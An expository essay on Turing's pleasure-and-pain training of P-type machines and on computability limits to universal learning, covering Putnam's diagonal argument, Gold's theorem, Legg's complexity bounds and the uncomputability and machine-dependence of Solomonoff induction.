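Training fills in the control digits. At first, an entry in the table may be U, for uncertain. When the machine reaches a situation marked U, it picks 0 or 1 at random, acts on it, and changes the entry to T0 or T1, where T means tentative. A pain signal turns every T in the table back to U. A pleasure signal turns every T into a D, for definite, which never changes.

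Copeland and Proudfoot give a simplified version of Turing's own five-situation example:

| Situation | Control digit | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | U | A |
| 2 | D0 | B |
| 3 | T1 | B |
| 4 | U | A |
| 5 | D1 | B |

Suppose that the trainer wants this machine to do A over and over. It starts in situation 2, and its two random choices happen to be 0 and then 1. Following the rules gives this run:

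| Step | Situation | Control digit | Action | Next situation | Trainer's signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | D0 | B | 4 | |
| 2 | 4 | U, becomes T0 | A | 3 | |
| 3 | 3 | T1 | B | 2 | |
| 4 | 2 | D0 | B | 4 | |
| 5 | 4 | T0 | A | 3 | |
| 6 | 3 | T1 | B | 2 | pain |
| 7 | 2 | D0 | B | 4 | |
| 8 | 4 | U, becomes T1 | A | 4 | |
| 9 | 4 | T1 | A | 4 | pleasure |
| 10 | 4 | D1 | A | 4 | |

By step 6 the machine has gone round the same loop twice, doing B, A, B each time. Pain clears the tentative entries for situations 3 and 4. At step 8 the machine chooses again in situation 4, and this time the digit is 1. Doubling 4 and adding 1 gives 9, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5, so the machine stays in situation 4 and keeps doing A. Pleasure then makes the tentative entries permanent. Turing's own sample run also got stuck, alternating between B and A until he broke the cycle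 with pain.

The run also shows how imprecise these signals are. The pain at step 6 erased the entries for both situation 3 and situation 4, because the signal doesn't identify the choice that caused it. Pleasure is even riskier. If the trainer had given it by mistake at step 6, all three entries in the loop would have been definite, and the machine would have repeated B, A, B forever. No later punishment could have changed this, whereas a human teacher who praises a wrong answer can usually correct the mistake the next day.

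### A universal machine, trained on paper

Turing wanted to see whether pleasure and pain could turn a P-type into a universal machine. He thought this was probably possible for the plain P-type, but not easy, because its separate memory units had no systematic arrangement. He therefore gave it a well-organised external memory. One part was a ring of 64 squares, which the machine could move along and write on. The 32 even-numbered squares held an address, which selected one digit from a main store of 2³² (about 4.3 billion) binary digits. The machine could read or change that digit.

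The machine had about 1,000 situations. In some of them, the control digit came from a memory unit or from a "sense line", a channel that carried a 0 or 1 from outside. Training could not change these sources. The trainer could see the machine's actions but not its table.

Turing began by letting the machine run for thousands of steps under continuous pain, so that no tentative entry lasted, while he varied the signals on some of the sense lines. He used the record of visible actions to work out a way to tell which situation the machine was in at any moment. He then observed it further, with less punishment, to find which situations depended on the sense lines and memory units, and so reconstructed the table. Next, he worked out for himself which control digits would make it the table of a universal machine. He started teaching only after this. He let the machine wander, giving pleasure for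 each right choice and pain for each wrong one. He also gave pain for irrelevant choices, so that the machine would not get trapped in a ring of situations that didn't matter.

The finished machine worked, executing instructions of 128 digits, each made up of four 32-digit addresses. It read the digits p and q at the first two addresses, wrote 1 − pq at the third, and took its next instruction from the fourth. The A-type also computes 1 − pq, and this operation is enough for any computation that fits in the store if the program can rewrite its own instructions.

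Turing called the method "perhaps a little disappointing" because it was not enough like the way a child would really be taught. The trainer had to find out how the pupil worked inside, design a mind for it, and then install the design one digit at a time. The experiment shows that two signals are enough to put a known program into a machine. The trainer had already worked out everything the machine learned, and the experiment did not test whether the machine could generalise.

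Turing was harsher about this kind of teaching in 1951. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024) quotes his warning that it would be easy to arrange a machine's experiences to build up a structure intended in advance. He called this "a gross form of cheating", almost as bad as hiding a man in the machine. His 1948 method fits the description closely, although he was not then trying to pass the result off as intelligence. He had started on methods closer to ordinary education, but found the work too laborious to do by hand.

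Half a century later, Chris Rouly tried P-types with no human trainer. *Artificial Intelligence Using P-Type Unorganised Machines* describes simulated mice that had to find food by smell in an enclosure with four feeding stations, only one of them active at a time. Relief of hunger served as pleasure. In a control group of 255 mice that could smell but not learn, none survived. Most of the 255 mice with a P-type controller also failed to survive. They lasted 2,870 steps on average, but three were still alive at about 20,000 steps, when Rouly ran out of time and stopped them. Those three had learned to stay near the food and not explore.

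The learning rule probably helped, since none of the control mice survived. But only about one mouse in 85 achieved lasting success with it, and the controllers chose from a library of ready-made behaviours that Rouly had supplied. A P-type mouse tries things at random and keeps whatever is followed by relief, so its survival depends heavily on what it tries first.

### Discipline and initiative

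Turing thought that intelligence would take more than a perfect method for producing universal machines. He wrote that an infant's mind needs both discipline and initiative to become intelligent, and that his experiments had dealt only with discipline. He called turning a brain or a machine into a universal machine "the extremest form of discipline". This discipline makes communication possible, because a universal machine can carry out any order given in the right form, but the machine does nothing until it gets an order. Turing defined initiative as whatever else intelligence requires, and said that the task was to find out what this is in people and copy it in machines.

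Turing saw two ways to give a machine discipline and initiative. One was to start with a universal computer, which already has all the discipline it needs, and program it to do more and more kinds of work while leaving more and more choices to the machine. The other was to start with an unorganised machine and try to develop discipline and initiative together. He thought people should attempt both.

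Turing's best clue to the nature of initiative was search. A typical problem that calls for initiative, he wrote, has the form "Find a number n such that...". Every program has a number, so finding a program that calculates some function quickly enough is also a problem of this form. The crudest method is to test 1, 2, 3 and so on, but Turing expected the number of a useful program to lie somewhere between 2^1000 and 2^1,000,000. A computer that had tested a billion billion numbers every second since the Big Bang would have reached only about 2^118.

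Turing therefore wanted to change what the machine searches through. A machine with a built-in system of logic could go through possible proofs until it proves that some number is a solution. This is still a search, but it may be much shorter. In practice, he expected a machine to combine several kinds of search. He called this "intellectual search" and thought research on machine intelligence would largely be about it.

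He compared it with two other kinds of search. One is evolution, which searches for combinations of genes that survive. He thought its success supported the idea that "intellectual activity consists mainly of various kinds of search". The other is "cultural search", in which a whole community looks for new techniques. Bull (2012) has since tried designing unorganised machines both by simulated evolution and by a "cultural" method based on imitation.

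The report ends with a chess experiment. A poor player faces either another poor player or a "paper machine", a person following written rules for choosing moves, without being told which. Turing wrote that the player "may find it quite difficult to tell", and that he had done something like this himself. Temtsin and Bartneck (2026), in *Turing's First Imitation Game*, suggest a reason for choosing poor players: studies of chess show that weaker players rely more on search and stronger ones more on recognising familiar positions, so a poor player thinks more like the machine. They also treat the difficulty of telling the opponents apart as a result that Turing reported, but he didn't record how many games were played or how often anyone guessed right. The paper machine also didn't learn, since it followed rules that somebody had written in advance.

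Turing suggested assuming for the time being that every problem can be reduced to finding a number, and reconsidering when one obviously could not. Predicting new data is a good candidate for such an exception. A search needs a test for each number it tries, but we can't use a test on past data to choose between programs that fit those data equally well and predict different things.

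## Can one program learn every computable pattern?

No program can learn every computable pattern. Any computable rule for choosing between programs that fit the past equally well fails forever on some computable sequence. Hilary Putnam proved this in 1963 in a critique of his fellow philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who wanted an inductive logic, a formula that gives the degree to which any evidence confirms any hypothesis. In a radio talk, Putnam treated such a formula as the design of a learning machine and argued that a "cleverest possible" one cannot exist. *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018) reconstructs the dispute.

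### Putnam's two conditions

Putnam wanted a formula that eventually detects every computable pattern, because he thought that actual scientific methods would do so. If the data follow a computable rule, the probability that the formula assigns to the correct next symbol must at some point rise above one half and stay there. He also wanted the formula to be computable, since otherwise nobody could follow it as a method. His version of this second requirement was a little weaker than the one later writers use, and his proof was more complicated. Later writers require that a computer can work out the probabilities, which makes the proof short.

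Any computable predictor can be used to build a computable sequence whose pattern it never detects. The probabilities it gives to 0 and 1 for the first bit add up to one, so at least one of them is one half or less. The sequence starts with a bit that has such a probability. Given that bit, the predictor assigns probabilities for the second, and the sequence again continues with a bit whose probability is one half or less. Repeating this step produces an infinite sequence, which is computable because the procedure is a program that prints it. The predictor never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half.

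The predictor loses −log₂ p on each bit, which is at least 1 when p is at most one half, so after n bits it has lost at least n. A rival that runs the program for the sequence predicts every bit with certainty and loses nothing, so the predictor's regret grows without limit. Therefore, no computable predictor is universally reliable, and none is universally optimal among computable predictors.

The proof needs one change if the predictor gives its probabilities only as better and better approximations, because a program may be unable to determine whether a probability is exactly one half. The program can instead use an estimate within 0.01 of the true probability. If it chooses 1 when the estimated probability of a 1 is at most 0.5, and 0 otherwise, the predictor never gives the next bit a probability above 0.51, so it still loses at least 0.97 per bit.

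### A rule that can't learn to alternate

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a simple rule for predicting from counts. After n bits, k of them ones, the probability of another 1 is (k + 1)/(n + 2). The rule works well for a biased coin: if 70 per cent of the tosses come up 1, its forecasts approach 0.7. This is what happens when Putnam's construction is applied to it, with ties going to 0:

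| Bits so far | Probability of a 1 | Next bit | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 1.58 |
| 01 | 2/4 | 0 | 1 |
| 010 | 2/5 | 1 | 1.32 |
| 0101 | 3/6 | 0 | 1 |
| 01010 | 3/7 | 1 | 1.22 |

When the counts of 0s and 1s are equal, the construction breaks the tie with a 0. There is then one more 0 than 1, so Laplace's rule gives 1 the lower probability and the construction adds a 1. The result is 010101..., which a Turing machine with two rules can print. Over the first hundred digits, Laplace's rule loses about 103 bits, slightly more than a predictor that always assigns probability one half.

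The rule is easy to improve by keeping separate counts for bits that follow a 0 and bits that follow a 1. The new rule soon learns to alternate, but the same construction defeats it with another trivial pattern, 001 followed by 0011 repeated forever. A rule that also looks two bits back would learn this pattern, but another sequence would defeat it.

Putnam pointed out that for every learning machine T there is another that learns everything T can learn "and more besides" (quoted in Belot 2020, *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*), so no learning machine is best. A machine that improves on T in this way can predict T's bad sequence for as long as the data match it, and copy T as soon as they don't.

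Belot also shows that each computable predictor learns only a very small part of the computable sequences, in a sense that mathematicians define with a game. Two players take turns adding a block of bits to a sequence, and a set of sequences is very small if one player can always keep the finished sequence out of it. If a predictor guesses each bit outright, a player can always make it fail by adding a single bit each turn, the opposite of the predictor's guess. Belot's result uses a computable version of this idea. This kind of smallness is not a probability, and it doesn't measure how often the world produces sequences that a predictor can't learn.

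### Carnap's answer, and Putnam's alternative

Carnap replied that his published methods did not assume that the data came in any order, so Putnam's difficulty did not apply to them. For ordered data, he would consider only "laws of finite span", in which the next symbol depends on a fixed number of symbols just before it. Putnam's example was a row of objects in which those at prime-numbered positions are red. Carnap thought no physicist would seriously consider such a law. Putnam answered that existing scientific methods could establish it, so a formula meant to reconstruct those methods had to be able to establish it too.

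Laplace's rule also fails Carnap's standard, since "the opposite of the last bit" is a law of finite span. A better formula could learn all the exact laws of finite span, because a program can list them. The proof doesn't rule out such a formula, because Carnap's restriction drops the requirement that the method detect every computable pattern.

Putnam thought that only formulas like Carnap's had this defect. A scientist who always accepts the earliest proposed hypothesis that fits the data will settle on the true one, if it is computable and somebody proposes it. Putnam complained that Carnap's approach implied that "science could in principle be done by a moron (or an electronic computer)".

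Sterkenburg develops an objection by the philosopher Kevin Kelly and colleagues, and asks where the proposed hypotheses come from. If a program supplies them, it must leave out some computable hypotheses, because no program can list all the computable sequences and nothing else. If something uncomputable supplies them, the whole method is uncomputable, and a formula like Carnap's could succeed with the same help. Both approaches therefore face the same limit. The American researcher Ray Solomonoff later tried to get round it by relaxing the demand for computability.

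### Naming the right program

In 1967 E. Mark Gold studied learners that identify a language, meaning a set of strings, instead of making predictions. A language is decidable if some program that always finishes correctly determines whether any given string belongs to it. The learner receives every string in turn, correctly labeled as in or out of the language, and names a program after each one. It identifies the language in the limit if, from some point on, it always names the same correct program. It doesn't have to detect when it has reached that point.

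Even with complete and correct labels, no computable learner can identify every decidable language. *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (Papazov and Flammarion, 2025) states Gold's theorem for computable functions, and a short argument proves it for languages. Suppose that the labels are bits and that some computable learner succeeds on every decidable language. After any finite string of labels, the rest could be all zeros or all ones. These are two different decidable languages, so no single program is correct for both, and the learner must change its program in at least one of the two cases. A program can try longer and longer runs of zeros and of ones until it finds such a change, add that run to the labels, and repeat. The resulting sequence of labels is computable, so it describes a decidable language, but the learner changes its program infinitely often and never settles on one.

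Gold's theorem differs from Putnam's. *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (2026), a paper on predicting prices, points out that a learner can predict correctly without settling on one program, since it might switch forever between programs that all compute the same thing. Gold's impossibility result holds even if such switching counts as success, according to Zeugmann and Zilles's *Learning Recursive Functions* (2007).

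Naming a program that computes a function can also be easier than predicting the function's values. A function is self-describing if its value at 0 is the number of a program that computes it. A learner can identify any such function by reading the first value. But no computable predictor that always gives an answer, whatever the data, can learn to predict all self-describing functions. A predictor that ran the program named by the first value would not always give an answer, because on other data that program may never finish.

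One learner can identify every self-describing function. Another can identify every function that is 0 from some point on, by always guessing that the remaining values are 0. The Latvian mathematician Jānis Bārzdiņš proved that no computable learner can identify all the functions in both groups, so two successful learners can't always be combined into one that learns everything either can. Predictors that always finish computing are easier to combine. Zeugmann and Zilles show that if a program can list such predictors, one computable predictor can learn everything that any of them learns.

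Lenore and Manuel Blum extended Gold's work in 1975 by studying learners whose every hypothesis must agree with all the data so far, whatever the data and their order. They found that such a learner exists for a class of functions exactly when there is one computable limit on running time such that every function in the class has a program that stays within it on all but finitely many inputs. In general the limit may depend on the function's output as well as its input, but for yes-or-no functions it need depend only on the input. The classes of yes-or-no functions that these learners can learn are exactly the predictable ones.

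### What a learner can cover

These theorems still allow very general learners. Learning by enumeration, which goes through a list of hypotheses and predicts with the first one that fits the data, works for any set of always-finishing programs that a program can list. One such set contains every program in which each loop's number of rounds is fixed before the loop starts. These programs compute the primitive recursive functions, which include almost everything people calculate in practice.

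Bārzdiņš and his colleague Rūsiņš Freivalds showed that a computable predictor can learn a whole class of computable functions if and only if one computable time limit t(x) covers the class. This means that every function in the class has a program that takes at most t(x) steps on each input x, except perhaps on some early inputs. The predictor uses a modified version of every program, which stops if it exceeds t(x) steps on input x and answers 0 instead. To allow for programs that start slowly, it also uses versions with higher limits on the early inputs. All these modified programs finish, so a computer can list them and learn by enumeration. The list includes a program for every function in the class.

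For sequences of bits, the predictor can take majority votes within larger and larger blocks of the list. The number of mistakes then grows only with the logarithm of the right program's position. If that program is millionth on the list, the predictor makes at most about 80 mistakes instead of up to 999,999.

The time limit can be large, such as 2ˣ steps, or 2 to the power 2ˣ. Computing which objects are red in Putnam's row, where red falls at the prime positions, takes well under 2ˣ steps, so a computable learner can find the pattern that Carnap was willing to ignore.

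But the learner must take longer than the limit. To compute its bad sequence, a program runs the learner on each successive stretch of data and reverses its guess. If this work fitted within the limit, the bad sequence would be one the learner is supposed to learn. So the learner must keep exceeding the limit, however far the data go on. A higher limit allows a more general learner, which must be slower still, and no computable learner works for every limit.

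Papazov and Flammarion prove that a learner can identify every computable function in the limit if each example also comes with a rough upper bound on how long the answer took to compute. The learner can then reject a program that takes far too long without knowing whether it would ever finish. They compare ordinary examples, which give only answers, with human teaching, where a teacher also shows the steps.

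This extra information doesn't make universal prediction possible. The learner finds out how long a value took to compute only after predicting it. A program that outputs the opposite of each prediction can also output its true running times, and every prediction will still be wrong.

### Powerful predictors can't be simple

A predictor's bad sequence is hardly more complicated than the predictor. Legg made this precise in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something on a chosen universal machine. If a predictor p guesses each bit outright and has complexity K(p), its bad sequence has complexity at most K(p) + c, where c is the same for every predictor. This is because a program for the sequence needs only p and a few instructions for running p and reversing its guesses.

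Now suppose that p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n. Its bad sequence can't be one of them, so that sequence has complexity greater than n. It follows that K(p) + c > n, or

K(p) > n − c.

A predictor that learns all sequences up to a million bits of complexity must therefore contain about a million bits itself, even with unlimited time and data. The sequence that Laplace's rule failed to predict was so simple because every short rule misses some pattern that is nearly as short.

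About n bits are also enough. Some programs of up to n bits print forever, and others eventually stop printing. Legg builds a predictor that contains the number h of programs that print forever. To predict the next bit after k bits, it runs all the programs until h of them have printed k + 1 bits, then picks one whose first k bits match the data and predicts its next bit. For large enough k, only the h programs that print forever can print k + 1 bits. Storing h takes about n bits. No short program can compute h from n, because that would make the whole predictor short and contradict the theorem. The predictor can't compute h from the data either, so its designer has to supply it.

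The theorem is about predictors that learn every sequence up to some complexity. A simple predictor can still learn many sequences far more complex than itself. For example, a predictor that looks for repetition can learn a sequence that repeats the same million random bits forever. Legg gives a short predictor that learns every sequence whose first n bits take fewer than 2ⁿ steps to print, for all large n. After seeing n bits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps and predicts the next bit using one whose output matches the data. With 50 bits of data, one prediction takes up to about 5 × 10³⁰ steps. The sequences that require a complex predictor are therefore ones that nobody could compute very far in practice.

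Legg also proves that any consistent system of axioms has a complexity limit, which he puts at around 1,000 bits for reasonable systems. For any complexity above the limit, the system can't prove that a particular program learns every sequence up to that complexity, even though such programs exist. He concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. This conclusion follows only for predictors meant to learn every sequence up to a given complexity. A proof can still show that a predictor learns every sequence that can be computed within a time limit, as Legg's own proof does.

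### Would it help to allow mistakes?

Turing answered the mathematical objection by saying that an intelligent machine may make mistakes. That reply doesn't work here, because universal reliability already allows any finite number of mistakes. A predictor that guesses each bit outright gets every bit of its bad sequence wrong.

A weaker standard would allow infinitely many mistakes as long as they became rare, but a predictor that is always wrong fails this standard too. If the predictor chooses its guesses at random, the construction uses whichever bit the predictor is less likely to guess, so on average the predictor does no better than tossing a coin. Zeugmann and Zilles report that the impossibility remains in Gold's setting even if the final program may be wrong on finitely many inputs. *The tolerant learning hierarchy for c.e. sets* (2026) gives a rule for accepting near misses under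 which some uncomputable learner succeeds on every set that a program can list, but no computable learner does.

We could instead ask for calibration, meaning that events forecast at 70 per cent happen about 70 per cent of the time. On 010101..., Laplace's rule gives forecasts that approach one half, and half of the bits are ones, so the rule is roughly calibrated although it never learns the pattern. But no computable forecaster is calibrated on every sequence. *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* cites a result by the mathematician Vladimir V'yugin that a random procedure can make any computable forecaster miscalibrated with probability as close to one as desired.

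A learner may still do well on all the data its users care about. The proof defeats each predictor with a sequence built by reversing that predictor's own answers. There is no particular reason to expect natural data to be generated this way, but an opponent who has the program can produce such data. The same paper applies this to trading, showing that for every program that always predicts a market's next move, there is a computable price history on which it is wrong at every step.

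### Are people any better?

If a computer could in principle imitate a person's predictions, the proof also applies to that person. There would be some computable sequence they never learned to predict, even if they lived forever and never got tired. The theorem gives no reason to think people are better learners than machines can be. Putnam's case against Carnap relied on the claim that actual scientific methods would eventually detect any computable pattern. That claim is false if scientists' predictions are computable, so the theorem also weakens Putnam's case.

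The limit also applies to learners that work together. If one program could imitate a whole scientific community, including how its members invent hypotheses and correct each other, then there is some computable sequence that the community can't learn either.

Putnam's claim about scientists could be true only if something in human invention is uncomputable. Sterkenburg asks how we would know that. A record of past discoveries could not settle the question, because the record is finite and some program would reproduce all of it.

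## Does Solomonoff induction give a universal learner?

Solomonoff induction gives a learner that comes to predict every computable sequence, but no computer can run it. Ray Solomonoff proposed it in 1964. It averages the predictions of all programs rather than choosing one that fits the past, and gives more weight to shorter programs and to those that have predicted well so far. Researchers still disagree about what this achieves. Sterkenburg concluded in March 2026 that there can be no universal prediction method. Six months later, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland defended a version of Solomonoff's method as the best that any learner could do with unlimited computing time (*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, 2026).

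### A weighted average of predictors

The method starts from a list of sources. A source μ assigns every finite string x a probability μ(x), which is the chance that its output begins with x. Each source is also a predictor: to get its forecast for the next bit, divide the probability of the longer string by the probability of the shorter one. Give every source on the list a weight w(i) greater than zero, so that all the weights add up to at most 1. The mixture is

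ξ(x) = Σ w(i) μᵢ(x).

After the string x, the mixture gives a 1 the probability ξ(x1)/ξ(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1.

Suppose the list has only three sources. One alternates 0101..., one prints only 0s, and the third tosses a fair coin. Their weights are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If the data turn out to be 0101..., the mixture develops like this, with each source's column showing its weight times the probability it gave to the bits so far:

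| Bits so far | Alternating | Only 0s | Fair coin | ξ | Probability of the correct next bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 |
| 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| 01 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 5/6 |
| 010 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/16 | 5/16 | 9/10 |
| 0101 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/32 | 9/32 | 17/18 |

The first 1 eliminates the source that prints only 0s, and every further bit halves the coin's share. The values in the ξ column never fall below 1/4, the weight of the alternating source. The mixture's total loss on a string x is −log₂ ξ(x), so its loss on this sequence never exceeds 2 bits, however long the sequence gets.

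The general proof is just as short. Adding up a predictor's losses of −log₂ p gives −log₂ of the product of its probabilities, which is the probability it gives to the whole string. The sum ξ(x) contains the term w(i)μᵢ(x), and none of its other terms is negative, so ξ(x) ≥ w(i)μᵢ(x). The mixture's regret relative to source i is therefore

log₂ [μᵢ(x) / ξ(x)] ≤ −log₂ w(i).

The length of x doesn't appear in the bound. The proof also makes no assumption about where x came from, so the bound holds even if no source on the list produced the data.

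The list can contain every computable source, with a weight of 2⁻ᵏ for a source with a k-bit program. These weights add up to at most 1 if no program is the beginning of another. A source with a 50-bit program has a weight of 2⁻⁵⁰, so the mixture's total loss exceeds the source's by at most 50 bits, however long the sequence. If the source follows an exact rule, its own loss is zero, so the mixture loses at most 50 bits in total and gives the correct next bit a probability of one half or less at most 50 times. A learner that tried the 50-bit programs one by one might have to eliminate about a quadrillion of them before finding the right one.

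Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, state the same guarantee in terms of errors. On a computable sequence with a k-bit program, the probabilities that the mixture gives to the wrong bits add up to at most k ln 2 plus a constant. For a 50-bit program, k ln 2 is about 35. Because the total is finite over an infinite sequence, the probability of the wrong bit must approach 0, and the probability of the correct bit must approach 1.

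Solomonoff proved a similar theorem for random sources. The squared differences between the mixture's probabilities and the true ones have an expected total of at most about 0.35k plus a constant, where 0.35k is about 17 for a 50-bit source. The mixture's forecasts therefore approach the true probabilities with probability 1.

This mixture is universally reliable, and its regret relative to every computable predictor stays bounded even on data that no computer could generate. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Mark Schervish, who remarked that, as far as he knew, nature is not "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians".

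### When only some of the data follow a rule

The 50-bit guarantee covers the prediction of a whole sequence, but often only part of the sequence matters. Bauwens and Kuznetsov give the example of a learner that sorts films into colour and black-and-white. It receives a sequence in which film files alternate with their correct labels. The rule for the labels may be short, but any realistic source of films would be very complicated, and the usual bound includes the complexity of both.

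They prove that the errors on the labels still shrink to zero. The sum of the squared errors is bounded by an amount that depends on the length of the labelling program, provided the program runs within a fixed time limit. The plain sum of the errors has no fixed bound. Even if every label is 0, there are lists of N films for which the sum reaches at least a constant times log N/(log log N)². This lower bound grows very slowly, and a variant called online algorithmic probability keeps the sum bounded. Still, when a simple rule sits within complicated data, the original method's total error can be larger than the length of the rule would suggest.

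### Programs that stall

Putnam's theorem implies that no computer can run the mixture of all computable sources. According to Sterkenburg, Solomonoff noted this limitation in 1964, and some of his other proposals instead included every program, even those that stop producing output. Leonid Levin, a student of the Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, made this idea rigorous around 1970.

The programs run on a monotone machine, which reads a stream of input bits and writes a stream of output bits that it can never erase. If fair coin tosses supply the input, the machine becomes a random source. For example, one such machine reads a single bit. If the bit is 0, it prints 0s forever, and if the bit is 1, it prints a single 1 and then stalls. Its output begins with 1 with probability one half. An ordinary source would have to divide that half between 10 and 11, but this machine gives both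 probability zero.

A function that can lose probability in this way is a semi-measure. It satisfies

ν(x0) + ν(x1) ≤ ν(x),

where an ordinary source would have an equals sign.

A computer can't always calculate ν(x) for such a machine, because it can't tell whether a program that has stopped printing will print more later. But it can approximate ν(x) from below. It starts with an estimate of zero and runs the machine on all possible inputs in parallel. Whenever it finds a k-bit input that makes the output begin with x, it adds 2⁻ᵏ to the estimate, unless that input extends one it has already counted. The estimate never falls and it approaches ν(x), but it never shows how large the remaining gap is. Functions that a program can approximate in this way are called semi-computable.

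A program can list all monotone machines, just as it can list all Turing machines, so there is a universal monotone machine that can imitate any other. When coin tosses supply its input, the first few choose a machine and the rest serve as that machine's input. Its output probabilities are therefore a weighted mixture of all the semi-computable semi-measures. This mixture is also a semi-computable semi-measure, so the class contains a universal member, unlike the class of computable sources. Levin's *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (1984) proves that this member is the largest in the class, up to a constant factor.

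Putnam's construction doesn't work directly against the universal member. The construction has to find a next bit whose probability is about one half or less, but one can never confirm that a probability is small from estimates that can still rise.

### A second diagonal argument

The method predicts by dividing ξ(x1) by ξ(x). A program can approximate both numbers from below, but if the estimate of ξ(x) rises after the estimate of ξ(x1) has settled, their ratio falls. The estimates of the prediction can therefore go down as well as up. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, proved that no program can avoid this, because the predictions are not semi-computable.

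Sterkenburg has a simpler proof. Suppose that some program could approximate the predictions from below. The sequence 1111... is computable, so after enough 1s the predictor must give another 1 a probability above one half. The rising estimates will eventually exceed one half too, so a second program that tries longer and longer runs of 1s in parallel will find such a point. There it adds a 0, to which the predictor gave a probability below one half, and then it adds 1s again. The sequence that continues with 1s forever is also computable, so the probability of a 1 must again rise above one half, and the program adds another 0. Repeating this produces a computable sequence with infinitely many 0s, each of which the predictor gave a probability below one half. But the predictor is supposed to converge on every computable sequence, so the program that approximates it cannot exist.

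A predictor fails at every bit of Putnam's sequence but only occasionally on this one. However, constructing this sequence requires less information, because the construction only has to confirm that some probabilities are large.

The predictions are still limit-computable. Leike and Hutter compare this to an "anytime algorithm", which gives a provisional answer whenever someone stops it. The answer will be close to the correct value if the program has run for long enough, but nobody can tell whether it has. Anyone who needs a forecast has to stop the program at some point, and they need a computable rule for when to stop if they are to have a procedure to follow. But adding such a rule turns the program into a computable predictor, so Putnam's argument applies to it.

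Adjusting the definition doesn't help. Solomonoff suggested rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to one after every string, but the rescaled predictor is still only limit-computable. Leike and Hutter show that leaving out the programs that eventually stall gives a predictor that, for some universal machines, is not even limit-computable. Nor is any limit-computable predictor universal for the class of all limit-computable predictors. These are exactly the predictors that a computer could run if it had a device that solved the halting problem, and with such a device, Putnam's original construction defeats each of them.

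### The choice of universal machine

A program that takes 50 bits on one universal machine may take more on another, but the difference is limited because the second machine can run a simulator of the first. If the simulator takes 1,000 bits, the program takes at most 1,050, and the regret bound rises from 50 bits to 1,050. The extra 1,000 bits don't grow with the data, so they don't affect whether the mixture converges, though they can greatly change its predictions in the short run.

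Given any universal machine U, we can build another, V. If V's first input bit is 0, it prints ten 0s and then 1s forever. If the first bit is 1, V passes the rest of its input to U. V is universal because it can do anything U can with one extra bit of input. If U gives a string of ten 0s a probability of 1 per cent, V gives it 50.5 per cent, of which 50 percentage points come from inputs that start with 0. After ten 0s, V therefore predicts a 1 with a probability of at least 99 per cent.

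If another 0 comes instead, the special program drops out and V agrees with U from then on. V has lost only one bit more than U in total, because it lost about 6.7 bits more on the eleventh bit but about 5.7 bits less on the first ten. A similar machine could switch after a million 0s and still lose only one bit more than U overall. The regret bound therefore doesn't prevent a universal predictor from being almost certain of something false at a moment chosen in advance.

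*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) calls machines like V "gruesome", after a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Goodman called an emerald "grue" if it is green and people have observed it, or if it is blue and they have not. All emeralds observed so far are both green and grue, but the two descriptions give different predictions for the next one. "Green" looks simpler only in a language that has a word for green and none for grue.

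Defenders reply that the machine matters only for short sequences. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, suggest putting existing knowledge, in the extreme case all of science, before the data. The combined string would be long, so most predictions would hardly depend on the machine. This is reasonable if nobody chose the machine with that string in mind. But a machine like V could still be set to switch just after the scientific record ends, so the reply reduces the problem but gives no reason to reject such a machine.

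The forecasts of two universal machines eventually converge, except on a set of sequences to which both machines assign probability zero. Sterkenburg points out that such exceptions exist for any two universal machines.

### Does Occam's razor do any work?

Solomonoff induction gives shorter programs more weight and provably succeeds, which seems to justify Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations. Sterkenburg doubts that the preference for short programs explains the success. The regret proof needs only a positive weight for every source, so a mixture with quite different positive weights would still converge on every computable source.

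He supports this with a theorem about how universal mixtures are generated. The usual definition feeds fair coin tosses to a universal machine, so a program's probability depends only on its length. With a coin that lands on 1 seven times out of ten, the probability would also depend on how many 1s the program contains. Yet across all universal machines, fair and biased coins produce exactly the same class of predictors. Whether a given predictor prefers short programs therefore depends on how we describe it.

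The sources have to be ranked somehow, because the weights add up to at most 1. No more than 2ᵏ sources can have a weight of 2⁻ᵏ or more, so all but a few of the infinitely many sources must have tiny weights. The mathematics does not determine which sources should get the larger weights. Ranking them by program length gives a convenient bound for each source, but the lengths depend on the machine, and for any predictor there is some code in which the strings it favours are the short ones. Occam's razor therefore affects how quickly the mixture learns a particular source, but it isn't needed to show that the mixture learns them all.

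### Neth's dilemma

Solomonoff called his method a "gold standard", an ideal that practical systems could approximate. One way to approximate it is to limit how long each program may run, and raise the limit as faster computers become available. Neth argues that defending the method as an ideal to approximate undermines the other defence, that differences between universal machines disappear in the long run.

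The second defence depends on the fact that every universal mixture gives some probability to every computable sequence. By Putnam's argument, a computable approximation gives probability zero to at least one computable sequence. Different approximations may rule out different sequences, so two of them may disagree forever. Neth cites a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart which shows that if one predictor gives some probability to events that another gives probability zero, the first must also give some probability to the two approaching complete disagreement as they receive more of the same evidence.

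For example, suppose one predictor treats all data as tosses of a fair coin, and another assigns probability 1 to every bit being 0. On the sequence 0000..., the first always gives the next 0 a probability of one half, while the second is always right. Sterkenburg points out that any computable predictor, even one as crude as these, counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction, given a suitable universal machine and suitable limits on time.

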